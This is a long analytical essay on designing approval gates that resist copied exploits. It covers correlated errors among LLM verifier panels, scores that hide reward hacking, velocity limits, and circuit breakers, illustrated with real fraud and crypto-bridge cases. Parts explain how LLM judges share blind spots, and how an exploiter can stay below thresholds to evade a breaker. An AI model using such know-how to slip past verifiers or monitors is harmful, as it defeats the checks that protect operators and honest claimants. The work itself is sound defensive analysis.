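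Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the two comparisons disagree in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

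The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that its results might not generalise. They concluded that the usual calculation overstates the reliability of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

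Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical reason to expect such a result. In their model, every version comes from the same pool of possible programs, so each input *x* has one difficulty, θ(*x*), which is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions then fail together with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance is never negative, so versions from one pool cannot on average do better than versions that fail independently. They do equally well only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions made by different methods, where the inputs that are difficult for one method may not be difficult for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so the versions can do better than if they failed independently.

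For example, suppose half of all bad claims rely on forged photographs and half on forged receipts. Two verifiers each accept 9% of the forged photographs and 1% of the forged receipts, for an average of 5%. Together they accept (0.09² + 0.01²)/2 = 0.41% of bad claims, more than the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. If we replace one of them with a verifier that accepts 1% of the photographs and 9% of the receipts, the pair accepts 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.09% of each kind, so an exploiter gains nothing by switching between photographs and receipts. Every verifier here has the same average error rate, but the first pair accepts more than four times as many bad claims as the second.

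In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents calculated the circle that runs through three points, although the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages did not help much. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

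Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. As at the invented gate, a vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, even a very large one, but not a mistake that two of the three share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

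### How many votes a panel is worth

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding models from other companies to a gate that uses one as a verifier, easy as that is to do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better verifiers therefore make fewer errors, but they share a larger fraction of the errors they do make.

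Statisticians summarise this overlap as an effective number of votes. Suppose *n* verifiers have equal error rates and the errors of each pair have correlation *ρ*. Correlation multiplies the variance of their average error by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, the same factor as for a gate's yearly total of errors, so the panel is as precise as this many independent verifiers:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

However many verifiers the operator adds, the result never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

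| Correlation between errors | 3 verifiers | 5 verifiers | 9 verifiers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The invented gate's shared blind spot gives its three verifiers a correlation of 0.39. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same average correlation among nine real models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote scored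 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost no accuracy. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

Some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings, because Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of human labels, and people often disagreed about these sentences. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes.

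The overlap is larger among newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Five small open-weight models, each used with two styles of prompt, made ten judges worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, so the three were worth only 1.4 votes. Adding a copy of a model retrained from a different random seed increased a panel's worth by only 0.11 votes. Errors were more alike within a model family on one dataset but not on another.

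Mixing strong and weak models increased the number of effective votes, but a mixed panel isn't necessarily better. The leading models in the study erred on 11% of pairs on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.44 with one another. The small models, given the same style of prompt, erred on 34%, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the joint-failure formula, two leading models are wrong together about 5.5% of the time, and a leading model and a small one about 4.8%. If a gate required both models to accept, and they erred equally often in each direction, the mixed pair would wrongly refuse about 40% of honest submissions, compared with 16% for two leading models. Hossain and colleagues also found that a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

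The effective number of votes also can't be used to work out how often *all* the verifiers fail together, because it depends only on the correlation between pairs. Three verifiers that each err 5% of the time, with a pairwise correlation of 0.39, could all fail together on 2.1% of bad submissions or on none. The shared blind spot is close to the worst case. The operator of a gate that requires unanimous acceptance therefore has to measure joint failures directly.

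The operator also cannot detect a shared blind spot by tracking how often the verifiers disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that give scores. If a submission's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge overrated it by the same amount, the scores would not change. The operator therefore needs a reference outside the scores, such as a thorough investigation of some cases.

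*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports this happening with real models. One model solved school mathematics problems, and another checked the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Over several rounds of retraining, the checker's verdicts implied a steady error rate of about 3% in the solutions that went out, while the real rate varied between 14% and 32%. The same checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model and 55% of those from a much larger one, whose mistakes were more convincing. A verifier that recognises today's forgeries may therefore miss those made with a better model.

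### What makes verifiers differ

Another model that reads the same evidence may add little. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several procedures identical evidence on 300 factual claims. In one procedure, two models proposed findings and another audited them without knowing the proposers' conclusions. Using an auditor from a different model family made the verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of a single judge's. None of the procedures could look anything up, so a new model could only reinterpret the same evidence.

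Ghanem lists what two AI systems may have in common, including training data, an ancestor model, software tools and the method of checking. Buying the second system from a different company removes only some of this overlap, because companies train on much of the same public text. A fixed test such as a database match differs more fundamentally because it doesn't depend on a language model's estimate of what is plausible, but it can detect only the kinds of error it was built to find.

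At a refund gate, three image models that examine the same photograph of a broken lamp are likely to accept the same good fake. A better gate would use one image model, a match against the shop's sales records and a carrier's confirmation that the lamp came back. A perfect photograph doesn't help with the other two checks, so an exploiter has to find a separate way past each. Different evidence can still have a common origin, as in the South African funeral fraud, where four insurers all relied on the same false registration.

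An operator can measure how much two verifiers overlap by sending both of them submissions known to be bad. If each accepts 50 out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should accept about 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 of the same ones. With the invented blind spot, they would both accept about 21, and 150 bad submissions would give the operator a 95% chance of seeing at least one that all three verifiers accept. Confirming the naive figure of 0.0125% is much harder, since the operator would need to test about 24,000 bad submissions without all three verifiers accepting any of them. Butler and Finelli make the same point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where the required failure rates are so low that no experiment can establish independence. Such tests also cover only the kinds of fraud the operator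 thought to include.

In a simulation, Rajput and colleagues compared using several different verifiers with auditing items at random. A simple model classified items and learned from the ones a verifier rejected. With one verifier, which initially accepted 76% of the wrong answers, the final error rate was 25%. With four verifiers, each of which could reject an answer and had independently placed blind spots, it was 14%. Auditing a random 40% of items and training on the results reduced the error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most audits fell on items that the verifier already judged well.

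The simulation favours the four verifiers more than a real gate would, because it gave them independent blind spots, which the studies of real models did not find. It also measured the average error rate rather than the damage from one copied exploit. If 40% of approvals at the invented gate received an audit that could detect the exploit, the first catch would take an average of 2.5 copies. The operator could then stop the exploit, whereas four verifiers that all miss it would keep approving copies.

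### One verifier at KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues a crypto token called rsETH, which people can move between blockchains through a messaging system from LayerZero. Independent verifiers confirm that a transfer happened on one blockchain before the system releases funds on another. Each application chooses its verifiers and how many must agree. KelpDAO's transfers needed only one, run by LayerZero. On 18 April 2026 that verifier confirmed transactions that had never happened, and attackers took about $290 million.

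According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), KelpDAO chose a single verifier even though LayerZero and others had recommended several. LayerZero has an interest in this account, because the attackers deceived its own verifier and its system allowed applications to rely on only one. Since the theft, LayerZero has refused to confirm messages for any application that does so, which suggests that recommending several verifiers was not enough.

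LayerZero also argues that requiring several independent verifiers to agree would have stopped the attack, which is plausible if the other verifiers used different data sources. LayerZero's verifier used several sources itself, but the attackers corrupted some and disrupted the rest, so it relied on the corrupted ones. A backup source keeps a gate running when another source fails, but it serves as a check on that source only if the gate waits for both. An operator that wants this protection has to treat a missing answer as a refusal, or at least as a reason to pause, and accept that some legitimate transfers will be delayed.

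### Several viewpoints on one website

Certificate authorities, which issue the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, have made a second check compulsory. Before issuing a certificate, an authority usually asks the applicant to publish a code on the website or in its domain records, then looks up the code over the internet. Someone who diverts that lookup to another server can get a certificate for someone else's site. The authority's software works correctly but receives a false result, and repeating the lookup from the same place would give the same false result.

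The remedy is to repeat the lookup from distant parts of the internet. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards, has required authorities to do this since March 2025. Since September 2025, they have also had to refuse a certificate if too many locations fail to confirm the first result. The minimum number of additional locations began at two, rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and becomes five on 15 December 2026. One of them can fail to confirm the result without blocking the certificate. Since March 2026, the confirming locations must also span the regions of at least two regional internet registries, so several computers in one region are not enough.

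The authority Let's Encrypt had introduced such checks in February 2020. In 2021 Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues, who helped build its system, reported that checking from several locations stops the vast majority of attacks that divert traffic, based on simulations and on attacks they ran against their own test sites. The checks added negligible delay, and honest requests failed about as often as with a single location.

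All the locations run the same test and differ only in what they can see. This works because most diversions affect only part of the internet. An attack that diverts traffic from everywhere, or that takes over the website itself, defeats the check at every location. Checking from several locations rejects few honest applicants because their code normally looks the same from everywhere, whereas opinions about a photograph rarely match.

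### Unanimity or majority

Verifiers also refuse some honest submissions, and a gate that requires every verifier to accept refuses more of them than a single verifier would. Suppose each of the invented gate's three verifiers wrongly refuses 2% of honest submissions, independently of the others. One verifier alone would refuse about 200 of the gate's 10,000 honest submissions a day. The chance that at least one of the three refuses is 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.88%, so a gate that needs all three to accept would refuse about 588. If two acceptances are enough, the gate refuses an honest submission only when at least two verifiers wrongly refuse it, which happens about 12 times a day.

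| Rule | Bad submissions accepted, independent errors | Bad submissions accepted, shared 2% blind spot | Honest submissions refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 5% | 5% | 200 |
| All three must accept | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 588 |
| Two of three must accept | 0.73% | 2.3% | 12 |

If the verifiers' errors are independent, unanimity lets through 58 times fewer bad submissions than majority rule, which might justify the extra refusals. With the shared blind spot, it lets through only about 12% fewer, because a submission that fools all three verifiers passes under either rule. The operator would refuse another 576 honest people a day for that small reduction.

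The exploit that fooled the hypothetical gate's original verifier has about a 40% chance of passing if all the verifiers must approve, and about 44% if a majority must. If such an exploit appears once in ten years, requiring unanimity saves an average of $1.8 million a year compared with the single verifier. It also refuses about 142,000 more honest submissions a year, so it is worthwhile only if each additional refusal costs less than about $13. Majority rule saves about $1.7 million a year and refuses fewer honest submissions than the single verifier.

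This comparison assumes that the verifiers share only one blind spot. If two of them shared another, for example because they use the same underlying model, an exploiter could win a majority by fooling those two. Unanimity would still stop the exploit if the third verifier recognised it. Unanimity is therefore better when a verifier may be compromised, as at KelpDAO, or when the checks almost never refuse an honest submission, as with website certificates. For fallible judgements about documents and pictures, majority rule will usually be better because it refuses fewer honest submissions.

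A single strict verifier does not avoid the trade-off. When Rajput and colleagues used a stronger model to check hard mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 42% to about 5%. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly one in seven correct answers.

Wrongful refusals can also be correlated. If the three verifiers wrongly refuse the same honest people, requiring unanimity means refusing fewer than 588 of them a day, but a refused person gains little by asking a different verifier. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants, some of them unsuitable for the job, were picked by none, compared with 0.3% if the choices had been random. An appeal is therefore more useful if it brings in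 new evidence, or a person who can ask for it, than if it only goes to another verifier.

Majority rule also rarely needs all three verifiers to check an honest submission. The gate can run two first and call on the third only if they disagree, which would happen with about 392 of the 10,000 honest submissions a day. The average honest submission then needs 2.04 checks, while unanimity needs almost three. However, a copied exploit that passes the first two verifiers never reaches the third, which might have detected it. Running the third on a random sample of the submissions that the first two approve would give the operator a chance to notice such exploits.

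## Velocity limits

A velocity limit caps the number or total value of approvals in a given period. The gate only has to keep a running total, so the limit works even if all its verifiers miss the same exploit and nobody suspects fraud.

An operator has to choose what to count, what the limit applies to and how long the period lasts. A bank that lets each card withdraw $500 a day counts value per card over one day. A shop that allows 150 refunds a day for one product counts approvals for a class of requests. An operator could also set a limit for each applicant, each payee or the whole gate.

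If the limit counts only approvals, an exploiter can ask for more money each time. Raising each claim from $1,000 to $5,000 multiplies the loss by five without using more of the limit. A limit on total value prevents this, but one large honest claim can then use it up and block many small ones. Operators can apply both limits.

### Fixed windows and token buckets

The simplest velocity limit uses a fixed window, such as a calendar day, and resets the count when the window ends. If the cap is 150 a day, an exploiter can get 150 approvals in the ten minutes before midnight and another 150 in the ten minutes after. A period no longer than the window can overlap at most two windows, so at most twice the cap can pass during it. This doubling matters for an exploit that lasts a few hours, but over 60 days the boundary adds at most one extra day's allowance, for 9,150 approvals instead of 9,000.

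A token bucket prevents most of this burst. The bucket holds up to *B* tokens and gains *R* tokens a day until it is full. Each approval uses one token, and when none are left, submissions have to wait. Over *T* days the gate can spend the tokens it started with, which are at most *B*, and those it gains, which are at most *R* × *T*. Therefore

Approvals in time *T* ≤ *B* + *R* × *T*

A bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 150 a day (6.25 an hour) allows at most 20 + 6.25/3 ≈ 22 approvals in 20 minutes, compared with 300 under the fixed window. It allows at most 170 in a day and 9,020 in 60 days.

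A small bucket delays honest applicants who arrive together. If 40 honest submissions arrive at once, a full bucket lets 20 through immediately, and the last one waits a little over three hours. A bucket of 40 would remove the wait but also let an exploiter get 40 approvals at once.

### A cap on one class

Suppose all 500 daily copies of the exploit at the hypothetical gate are refund claims for one product, a class that normally receives 40 honest claims a day. The operator caps the class at 150 approvals a day. During the attack, the gate receives 540 claims a day in this class. If they arrive in random order, 150 × 500/540 ≈ 139 of the approvals go to copies of the exploit and about 11 go to honest applicants.

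With the cap, the gate grants about 8,300 wrongful approvals over 60 days instead of 30,000, and the loss falls from $30 million to $8.3 million. The cap helps even more if the exploit spreads. When the number of copies doubles every 20 days, the gate grants about 100,000 wrongful approvals without the cap, but it can't grant more than 9,000 in 60 days with it.

The limit also blocks about 29 of the 40 honest applicants each day, or roughly 1,730 over the whole attack. If the exploiter sends 5,000 copies a day, only about one honest applicant a day gets through. Sending 150 copies just after midnight shuts out everybody else until the next day, so someone could use the limit simply to stop other people's refunds.

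| Daily cap on the class | Wrongful approvals in 60 days | Loss | Honest submissions approved per day, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,800 | $2.8 million | 4 |
| 100 | 5,600 | $5.6 million | 7 |
| 150 | 8,300 | $8.3 million | 11 |
| 300 | 16,700 | $16.7 million | 22 |
| None | 30,000 | $30 million | 40 |

Raising the cap during an attack is a poor way to help honest applicants, because it lets through 12.5 more copies for every additional honest submission. Lowering the cap can block honest submissions even when there is no attack. If they arrive independently at an average of 40 a day, a cap of 50 would turn some away on about one day in twenty.

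A longer period avoids that problem. A cap of 1,500 approvals in 30 days also averages 50 a day, but chance variation alone would almost never reach it, because busy and quiet days offset each other. During the attack it limits the loss to about $2.8 million, the same as the cap of 50 a day. But if the operator also keeps the daily cap of 150, the attack uses up the 30-day allowance in 10 days, and nobody in the class gets a refund for the next 20 days.

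The cap of 150 compares well with requiring three verifiers to agree. If the exploit appears once in ten years, the cap saves an average of $2.2 million a year and turns away about 170 honest submissions a year. Requiring all three verifiers to agree saved $1.8 million and refused about 142,000 more honest submissions than a single verifier did. The cap turns away far fewer because it has almost no effect until an attack begins, whereas the verifiers refuse honest people every day.

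This comparison assumes that the copies all fall into one class. Suppose the gate treats each of 250 products as a class, divides its 10,000 honest submissions evenly among them, and caps each at 150 refunds a day. Each product then has room for 110 more refunds, so an exploiter who can spread 500 copies over five products gets all of them through. A cap on the whole gate doesn't solve this. Suppose the operator set it at 10,300 a day to leave room for busy days. The attack would raise the total to 10,500 submissions, and the gate would turn away about ten copies and 190 honest applicants each day.

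The operator also has to decide what happens to submissions above the limit. If the gate queues them, the queue grows by 390 a day and after 60 days holds 23,400 submissions, only about 1,730 of them honest. Even if the attack then stopped, the gate would take seven months to clear the queue at 110 a day, and it would pay every copy that nobody had removed. Sending the excess to a slower route with a stricter check preserves honest applicants' claims without guaranteeing payment to the exploiter. A class suddenly reaching its cap is also a warning that can trigger an automatic suspension.

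### Capping something scarce

A limit per applicant fails when an exploiter can easily get many identities, though it seems fairer because one person's fraud does not use up anybody else's allowance. If the invented gate allowed each customer one refund a month, an exploiter with 15,000 names could still submit all 30,000 copies in 60 days. In the Medicare catheter fraud, the claims used more than a million patients' identities but only a few suppliers, so a cap on each supplier would have been much tighter than a cap on each patient.

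The limit should apply to something that an exploiter needs for every payment and cannot easily replace. If each bank account can receive *N* approvals worth *v* each, an exploiter profits from opening another account whenever it costs less than *N* × *v*. With a limit of three $1,000 refunds per account, that threshold is $3,000. An exploiter with 50 accounts could take $150,000, and taking the full $30 million would require 10,000 accounts.

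An enrolled supplier may be harder to replace than a bank account, but only if enrolment is demanding. Hundreds of companies enrolled in Minnesota's housing programme, so a generous cap on each would have done little to limit total payments.

### Three refunds per bank account

The IRS tried a limit on refunds per bank account long before it adopted one permanently. According to TIGTA's *Processes Are Not Sufficient to Minimize Fraud* (2008), the agency once began sending paper cheques instead of electronic refunds when an account had more than five deposits. It abandoned the rule after a week because of complaints from small tax preparers, who were arranging loans and other products tied to their clients' refunds without setting up the separate accounts that the rules required.

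TIGTA recommended a new limit, noting that more than 700,000 accounts had each received three or more refunds in 2007, for a total of about $8.14 billion. The IRS refused, arguing that many shared accounts were legitimate and that counting deposits would not verify whose name was on the account. Both points were true, but a limit can reduce the damage from false refunds without identifying which refunds are false.

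Identity thieves were filing tax returns in other people's names and collecting the refunds. TIGTA's *Billions of Dollars in Identity-Theft-Related Tax Refund Fraud Go Undetected* (2012) identified about 1.5 million suspicious returns that the IRS had missed, with refunds of more than $5.2 billion. *IRS and Social Security Urged to Curb Tax Fraud and Identity Theft* (Cohn, 2012) reports testimony to Congress that 4,157 of these refunds went into ten accounts. One account received 590 refunds worth $909,267, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An IRS official replied at the hearing that tax preparers, families and Indian tribes might have good reasons to share accounts. TIGTA's *Detection Has Improved; However, Identity Theft Continues* (2013) still found an account that had received 446 suspicious refunds, worth $591,447.

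Since January 2015, the IRS has allowed only three electronic refunds per bank account or prepaid card. It converts any further refund into a paper cheque, which arrives in about four weeks, according to the IRS's *Direct deposit limits*. Under this limit, the account with 446 deposits would have received three electronic refunds, worth about $4,000 in total at the average amount. The other 443 would have become cheques, and banks usually ask for identification before cashing a cheque.

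The limit did not work fully in its first season. TIGTA's *Continued Refinement of the Return Review Program Identity Theft Detection Models* (2015) found that the IRS should have converted 18,127 refunds to cheques by early March, but 5,447 of them (30%) went out electronically. A program had counted deposit requests incorrectly, and staff had not loaded about 2.2 million returns into one of the fraud detection systems. The IRS corrected both faults, but TIGTA found in the next season that programming errors still let some deposits past the limit.

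The limit affected few people, since fewer than one in a thousand returns requesting an electronic refund named an account that appeared more than three times. Of the 12,680 refunds that the IRS did convert to cheques, recipients had cashed 11,446 by mid-May. Some of these cheques may have gone to families with shared accounts and others to thieves with false identification, so the figure does not measure how much fraud the limit prevented. In another 113 cases, the post office returned the cheque and the taxpayer gave the IRS a new address, but a programming error stopped the IRS from sending a replacement.

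Prepaid cards weaken the limit because they can be easier to get than bank accounts. Cohn reports that investigators confiscated more than 5,000 debit cards in one identity theft case in Tampa, Florida. At three refunds per card, those cards could have received 15,000 refunds.

Honest taxpayers who exceed the limit are now less certain to get a paper refund instead. The IRS's *Get your refund faster* still says they will, but its *Questions and answers about Executive Order 14247* says the agency generally stopped issuing paper refund cheques to individuals after 30 September 2025. A family that shares an account may need a second one to avoid a delay.

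### Ronin and Nomad

Bridges, which move crypto-assets between two networks, can lose money much faster than a tax agency can. In March 2022, attackers used five compromised keys to take more than $600 million from the Ronin bridge, which connects the Ethereum blockchain with the network behind the game Axie Infinity. According to *Ronin Network*, an anonymous article on the crypto news site Rekt, nobody noticed the theft for six days.

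On 6 August 2024, a faulty upgrade left the bridge open to theft again. The bridge normally releases funds once a withdrawal has enough votes from its operators. According to *Explained* (Behnke, 2024), the upgrade never ran the function that set the operators' total voting weight, so the number of votes required defaulted to zero.

The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that a first withdrawal at 9:37 UTC took about 3,996 ether, worth $9.8 million, and another at 10:11 took nearly $2 million in USDC, a token tied to the dollar. The Ronin team paused the bridge at 10:15. In a statement that day, the team said these were the largest amounts of each asset that one transaction could withdraw, and credited the limit with preventing further damage. The bridge held more than $850 million, so the two withdrawals took about 1.4% of its assets.

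A per-transaction maximum does not limit velocity, because it allows any number of transactions. Moving $850 million would have taken only 87 withdrawals of $9.8 million each. Rekt also mentions a daily limit, which would have given stronger protection, but the team's statement, as The Block reports it, describes only a per-transaction maximum.

The case doesn't show how well the limit would have held against a thief. An automated trading bot got ahead of other people trying to exploit the fault and made one withdrawal of each asset. Well-meaning hackers reported the problem to the Ronin team, and the bot's operators returned the money and received a $500,000 reward. A thief would have had every reason to keep withdrawing without reporting the fault. If the bridge had allowed $12 million a day and the theft had gone unnoticed for six days, as in 2022, thieves could have taken about $72 million,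 roughly an eighth of the loss that year. Honest users also lost access to the bridge until it reopened the following month, according to Coinspeaker's *Ronin Network Reopens Bridge after $10M Exploit in August*.

The Nomad bridge had a similar fault in August 2022 and lost almost all its funds. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* explains that one blockchain program checked incoming messages and Nomad's other programs relied on the result. According to CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis*, a routine upgrade set a value used in this check to zero, which let people bypass it. The first four withdrawals that Halborn, a security company, identified each took 100 units of a token tied to bitcoin. Other people then copied the transaction, replaced the address with their own and sent it again. Many wallets withdrew exactly $202,440 in USDC, and the total loss was about $190 million.

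No cap stopped the copying. A per-transaction limit as high as Ronin's would not have blocked a withdrawal of $202,440, and a per-wallet limit would have failed because each new copier brought a wallet and anyone can create more. A cap on the total value leaving the bridge would have applied to all the copiers together. At $12 million a day, it would have allowed only 59 withdrawals of $202,440 on the first day, although honest users trying to rescue their money would have had to compete with the thieves for that allowance.

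### Limits that intruders can remove

A velocity limit offers no protection against someone who can change it. In two attacks on prepaid debit cards in 2012 and 2013, hackers broke into financial institutions' systems, stole card data and eliminated withdrawal limits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*. The Christian Science Monitor's *How do you get 45 million from ATMs* explains that they needed only a handful of accounts because they had also raised the balances. Accomplices in many countries then used the account data to withdraw cash.

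In the December 2012 attack, thieves made more than 4,500 withdrawals in about 20 countries and took roughly $5 million, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency. The US Department of Justice alleges that in February 2013, teams in 24 countries took about $40 million in around ten hours. Dark Reading's *8 New Yorkers Indicted As Part of $45 Million Cyberheist* reports about 36,000 withdrawals in the February attack.

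The average withdrawal in both attacks was about $1,100, so the thieves took large sums by making many withdrawals from each account, which a velocity limit restricts. With ten accounts and a working limit of $1,000 a day on each, they could have taken at most $20,000 in February, counting two days' allowances because the attack ran over two calendar days.

The hackers could change both the balances and the limits after breaking into a card processor's network. An operator can make this harder by keeping a second count in a separate system that the gate's administrators cannot alter, such as one at the bank that releases the money. Separation helped at Ronin, where the maximum per transaction still applied after the upgrade had disabled the voting requirement. The operator can also require two people to approve any increase in the limits and delay it by a day, which is longer than the February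 theft lasted. These precautions also slow down legitimate changes. A shop that recalls a faulty product may suddenly need to pay 500 refunds a day, and its customers would have to wait until the new limit applied.

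## Circuit breakers that react to clusters of similar approvals

A velocity limit lets an exploit continue at the capped rate, so the hypothetical gate still lost $8.3 million in 60 days with a cap of 150 refunds a day. A circuit breaker automatically suspends approvals in the class once a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and the class stays closed until somebody reopens it. An alarm can use the same quantity, but it only notifies someone, who may be busy, unsure what the number means, or not authorized to stop payments.

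### The parts of a breaker

| Part | What it does | Choice at the invented gate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of similarity | Decides whether two submissions are alike | Refunds for the same product |
| Grouping | Collects similar approvals and counts them | Approvals per product per calendar day |
| Normal level | Gives the count to expect without an attack | 40 |
| Threshold | Sets the count that trips the breaker | 70 |
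| Action | Decides what happens to later submissions | They wait, and the gate approves none automatically |
| Rule for resuming | Says who reopens the class, and on what evidence | A named person, after checking a sample |

Many programs that group claims by similarity put claims A, B and C together if A resembles B and B resembles C, even when A and C have little in common. With a loose measure of similarity, thousands of honest claims can end up in one group, and the circuit breaker freezes all of them when it trips.

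### Finding submissions and accounts that move together

The simplest measure of similarity is an exact match on a field such as the product or the bank account. For text, a program can break each claim into overlapping three-word sequences and divide the number that two claims share by the number of distinct sequences across the two. "The lamp arrived broken and I would like a refund" has eight such sequences. Changing "broken" to "cracked" alters three of them, so the two versions share five of 11, an overlap of 45%. Two unrelated claims usually share almost none.

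Checking each of a day's 10,000 claims against every other would take about 50 million comparisons. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, avoids most of them. It assigns a random number to every three-word sequence and keeps only the smallest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their overlap. Repeating this 100 times gives each claim a short fingerprint. Comparing two fingerprints estimates the claims' overlap to within about five percentage points, and a computer can sort the fingerprints to group likely matches.

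Other methods ignore the content and look for accounts that do the same things at about the same time. Alex Beutel and colleagues described one such method, CopyCatch, in 2013. Facebook used it to find people who sold fake "likes" for pages. CopyCatch searches for groups of accounts that liked many of the same pages, each within a short time window. Strangers may happen to like the same page, but a large group of them is very unlikely to choose the same ten pages at the same ten times. The program starts from a few suspicious accounts and repeatedly adjusts the set of pages and times to include more matching accounts. Facebook ran it on a network of more than a billion users and 10 billion likes.

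SynchroTrap, which Qiang Cao and colleagues published in 2014, extended the idea to logins, photo uploads and other actions. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, at nearly the same time. SynchroTrap links two accounts when the share of their actions that match exceeds a threshold. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns.

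Fraudsters can hide in such data by also doing what ordinary users do. FRAUDAR, a 2016 method by Bryan Hooi and colleagues, therefore gives little weight to links with popular targets, which fraudsters can easily add as camouflage. In 2021 Facebook researchers described a system that classifies an account partly by the behaviour of the accounts around it, which its owner cannot easily control. They estimated that it reduced abusive accounts by 27% beyond what earlier methods had caught.

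Suppose 20 accounts at a refund gate each claim refunds for the same ten products, and the claims for each product arrive within a few hours of one another. Each product receives only 20 extra claims and stays below the threshold of 70, but honest customers would hardly ever claim the same ten products at nearly the same ten times. Checking for accounts with matching products and claim times detects groups of accounts that an exploiter uses repeatedly, but not accounts that make one claim each.

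### Setting the threshold

If the 500 copies and 40 honest claims arrive in random order from midnight, the breaker trips at the 70th approval, about three hours into the first day. By then the gate has approved 70 × 500/540 ≈ 65 copies, so the loss is $65,000 instead of $30 million. If the class stays closed for five days while staff fix the fault, about 200 honest claims have to wait, whereas the velocity limit of 150 a day blocked about 1,730 honest claims.

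A lower threshold would stop the exploit slightly sooner but trip the breaker more often by chance. The following figures assume that honest claims arrive independently at each of the gate's 250 products.

| Threshold | Copies approved before the trip | False trips a year, 250 products |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 170 |
| 65 | 60 | 16 |
| 70 | 65 | 1 |
| 80 | 74 | almost none |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 adds about $9,000 to the loss from an attack but prevents nearly all false trips. Holidays and faulty batches make real demand less regular than this, so an operator should set the threshold from the gate's own records.

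Small classes vary more in proportion to their size. A class that averages 4 approvals a day has a 0.00027 probability of reaching 13, more than three times its normal level, on any given day. An operator with 1,000 such classes would therefore see 0.00027 × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 100 false trips a year. A threshold of 16 would reduce this to about two, but would let through three more approvals before each genuine trip.

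### Catching a slow rise

An exploiter who can see how many honest refund claims the class receives, such as an employee, can add an average of 25 copies a day and always keep the daily total below 70. That yields 1,500 wrongful approvals in 60 days, or $1.5 million. An exploiter who cannot see the count and sends 25 copies every day trips the breaker in about four days, because the class receives 45 or more honest claims on nearly one day in four. If he sends 10 copies a day, he has an 89% chance of getting through all 60 days without tripping it and taking $600,000.

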